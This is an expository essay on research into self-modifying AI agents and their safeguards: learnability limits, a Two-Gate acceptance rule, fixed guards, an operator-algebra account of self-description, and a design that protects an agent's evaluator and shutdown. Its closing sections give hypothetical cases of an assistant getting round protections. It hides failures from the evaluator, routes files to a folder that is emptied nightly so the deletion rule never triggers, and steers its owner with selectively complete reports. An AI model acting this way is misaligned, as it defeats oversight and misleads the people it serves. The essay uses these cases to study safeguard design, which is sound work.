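Early results can be useless for predicting the effects of even the next few rewrites. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), which studies changes to the software around a fixed language model, constructs two cases with the same starting agent, the same first tests and the same first successor. In one case a later rewrite can still improve the agent, while in the other no later rewrite makes any difference. Measuring the first step cannot distinguish the two cases, because the update process may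 do anything afterwards.

### Staying able to learn

One way to limit what happens after an agent rewrites itself is to restrict which models it can reach by rewriting. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove in *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* how much restriction is needed for the agent to learn. Their result underlies the concern that an agent may lose the ability to learn from corrections.

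The VC dimension measures how flexible a family of models is. It is the largest number of examples that the family can sort into two classes in every possible way. Suppose an AI assistant decides which of its owner's files to keep by applying a polynomial formula to their age. A polynomial of degree 9 can match any set of decisions about ten files of different ages, so a match on those ten gives the owner no evidence of how the assistant will treat an eleventh.

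Suppose the assistant raises the degree whenever this improves the fit to its data. Each change looks like an improvement, but if the degree has no upper limit, the family can eventually fit any data. Wang and colleagues call this conflict the utility–learning tension, where a change can immediately raise the agent's utility but weaken the conditions that allow it to learn.

The theorem concerns the standard guarantee that, given enough examples from any source, a learner will almost certainly reach a model close to the best in its family. The guarantee survives self-modification if and only if all the models the agent could reach, taken together, have a finite VC dimension. Limiting each family separately isn't enough, because each could contain a single rule while the families together contain every possible rule.

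Wang and colleagues propose the Two-Gate rule, which sets two conditions for accepting a change. The new model must do better on separate validation data by a set margin, and it must belong to a family whose limit the designers fixed before seeing that data. With high probability, each accepted change then reduces the true error by at least $\tau$, which also limits the number of changes. If the assistant starts with an error rate of 30%, the best available model has 10%, and $\tau$ is 2 percentage points, it can accept at most ten changes.

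The proof assumes that the examples come independently from one fixed source, but the office assistant's notes describe its own past work, so its behaviour affects its future data. An agent that loses the guarantee may still be able to learn, because the guarantee covers the worst possible source of examples and a real one may be much easier. The proof that an agent will destroy its own guarantee assumes a utility function that directly rewards extra flexibility.

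### Must some part stay fixed?

The Two-Gate rule works only as long as the agent can't weaken it. Wang and colleagues point out that if the agent may modify the guard, the guard needs a guard of its own, and they don't claim to have solved this problem. The problem suggests, but doesn't prove, that some part of any safe self-modifying agent must stay fixed forever.

The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. It may rewrite even the program that searches for proofs, but every proof has to use the axioms and utility function in force at the time, so Perrier counts it among the designs that keep their standard of evaluation fixed. He cites earlier research concluding that anyone who built a Gödel machine would have to choose between an endless series of evaluators and one that they simply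 declare fixed. The machine would also face the Löbian obstacle if the benefit of a rewrite depended on trusting proofs its successor would later find with the same axioms.

Whatever carries out a change has to stay the same until the change is finished, but this doesn't mean any part is permanent. Suppose the assistant has two update routines that take turns rewriting each other, one each night. On any given night one of them stays the same, but after two nights both have changed.

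A lasting guarantee needs a property that survives every change. The assistant could replace its entire update routine if the new one also respects the limit on flexibility. Wang and colleagues suggest this as an alternative to a fixed guard, where each change to the guard must preserve the limit. But someone would then have to prove that each new routine preserves it. Löb's theorem may be an obstacle if the new routine approves further changes by finding proofs, and no checker can give the right answer for every possible routine. A fixed guard removes the need to prove anything about replacement guards, which is a good practical reason to use one even though logic doesn't require it.

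### What Perrier's algebra shows

Perrier argues for a deeper limit, using algebra. He represents three things a system does as operators, which turn one state into another: $U$ updates the system, $D$ applies the tests by which it tells its own features apart, and $R$ produces its description of itself. The commutator

$$[U, R] = UR - RU$$

is zero if it makes no difference whether the system first describes itself and then updates, or the other way round.

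His main theorem assumes that the self-description is built out of the tests, together with operations that the update leaves undisturbed. In that case

$$[U, R] = \sum_j A_j\,[U, D]\,B_j$$

for some operators $A_j$ and $B_j$. So if an update changes the tests, the effect normally carries over to the self-description. For example, if $R = D^2$, then $[U, D^2] = [U, D]D + D[U, D]$. A self-description written before the update and then carried forward will usually differ from one written afterwards.

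Perrier acknowledges that the terms can cancel. For example, suppose $D$ swaps two components of the state and $U$ doubles the second. The result of applying $U$ and $D$ depends on their order, but swapping twice changes nothing, so $D^2$ commutes with every update.

He then asks whether anything could identify the system as the same one throughout. He represents such an identity by a projector $\Pi$, an operator that picks out part of the state, and shows that if $\Pi$ commutes with both $U$ and $D$, it must also commute with $[U, D]$. This last condition follows from the other two, although he treats it as an additional restriction. If the example had a third component that neither $U$ nor $D$ acts on, such as a serial number, the projector onto that component would commute with both operators and with any self-description built from $D$ alone.

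Perrier therefore says in the body of the paper that the algebra alone does not rule out a stable identity, but his conclusion describes strong self-modification as the regime in which no unconditional identity exists. The theorem doesn't establish that, and the serial number is a counterexample within his own formalism, unless we add a philosophical reason why a serial number can't count as identity. His comparisons with the liar paradox and Jacques Derrida's philosophy of language are also interpretations of the algebra. The theorem supports the more modest claim that an agent that changes the tests behind its self-description should expect to have to rewrite that description.

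### Protected on paper and protected in practice

Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposes a practical design in which the agent can suggest changes to its model, prompts, memory and skills, but can't write to its permissions, evaluator, audit log or shutdown mechanism. These run under a different administrator's account and, for high-risk systems, can run on a separate machine. If a policy is missing or the evaluator is uncertain, the system refuses the change.

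The design protects much of the self-model as well. The agent's identity and permissions come from signed files, and estimates of its abilities come from benchmarks and completed tasks. The language model can summarize these records but can't rewrite them. Before each improvement, the agent predicts how the change will affect quality, cost and risk. If the predictions are badly wrong, the system gives less weight to the agent's later proposals. Comparing predictions with results gives the owner a regular check on whether the agent understands its own changes.

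Yang, who works for the company NextGen PlatformAI, proposes this but reports no implementation or experiment, so nobody yet knows how well it would work.

In such a design, it is easy to prove that the protected parts stay the same however many steps the agent takes, because no action available to it alters them. But the proof depends on the list of available actions, which is part of the declared model. If a fault in the operating system lets one program write to another's files, the list is incomplete and the conclusion may be false. Keeping the protected parts on a separate machine removes some of the ways the agent could alter them, but somebody still has to maintain that machine and install its updates.

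The agent can also influence a protected part without writing to it. Yang's evaluator includes tests based on the agent's past failures. If the office assistant changed how it records its work so that some failures no longer looked like failures, fewer of them would reach the evaluator. The evaluator would then pass a worse assistant, even though its own program was unchanged. To prevent this, the designers would have to protect the evaluator's sources of information as well as its code.

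Protecting a rule from edits also doesn't guarantee that its effect stays the same. Suppose "ask before deleting a file" is in a signed document that the assistant can't edit. The assistant could start moving old files to a temporary folder that another program empties every night. The rule would be intact and the assistant would never delete anything itself, but the files would still disappear without anyone being asked.

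The assistant could also loosen its limits by influencing the owner, who has to be able to change the permissions and the evaluator. If its reports persuade the owner to relax a limit, every access control has still worked as designed. Partly for this reason, Nayebi's agent has a separate objective for telling the truth, but a report can be entirely true and still leave out what the owner needed to know.
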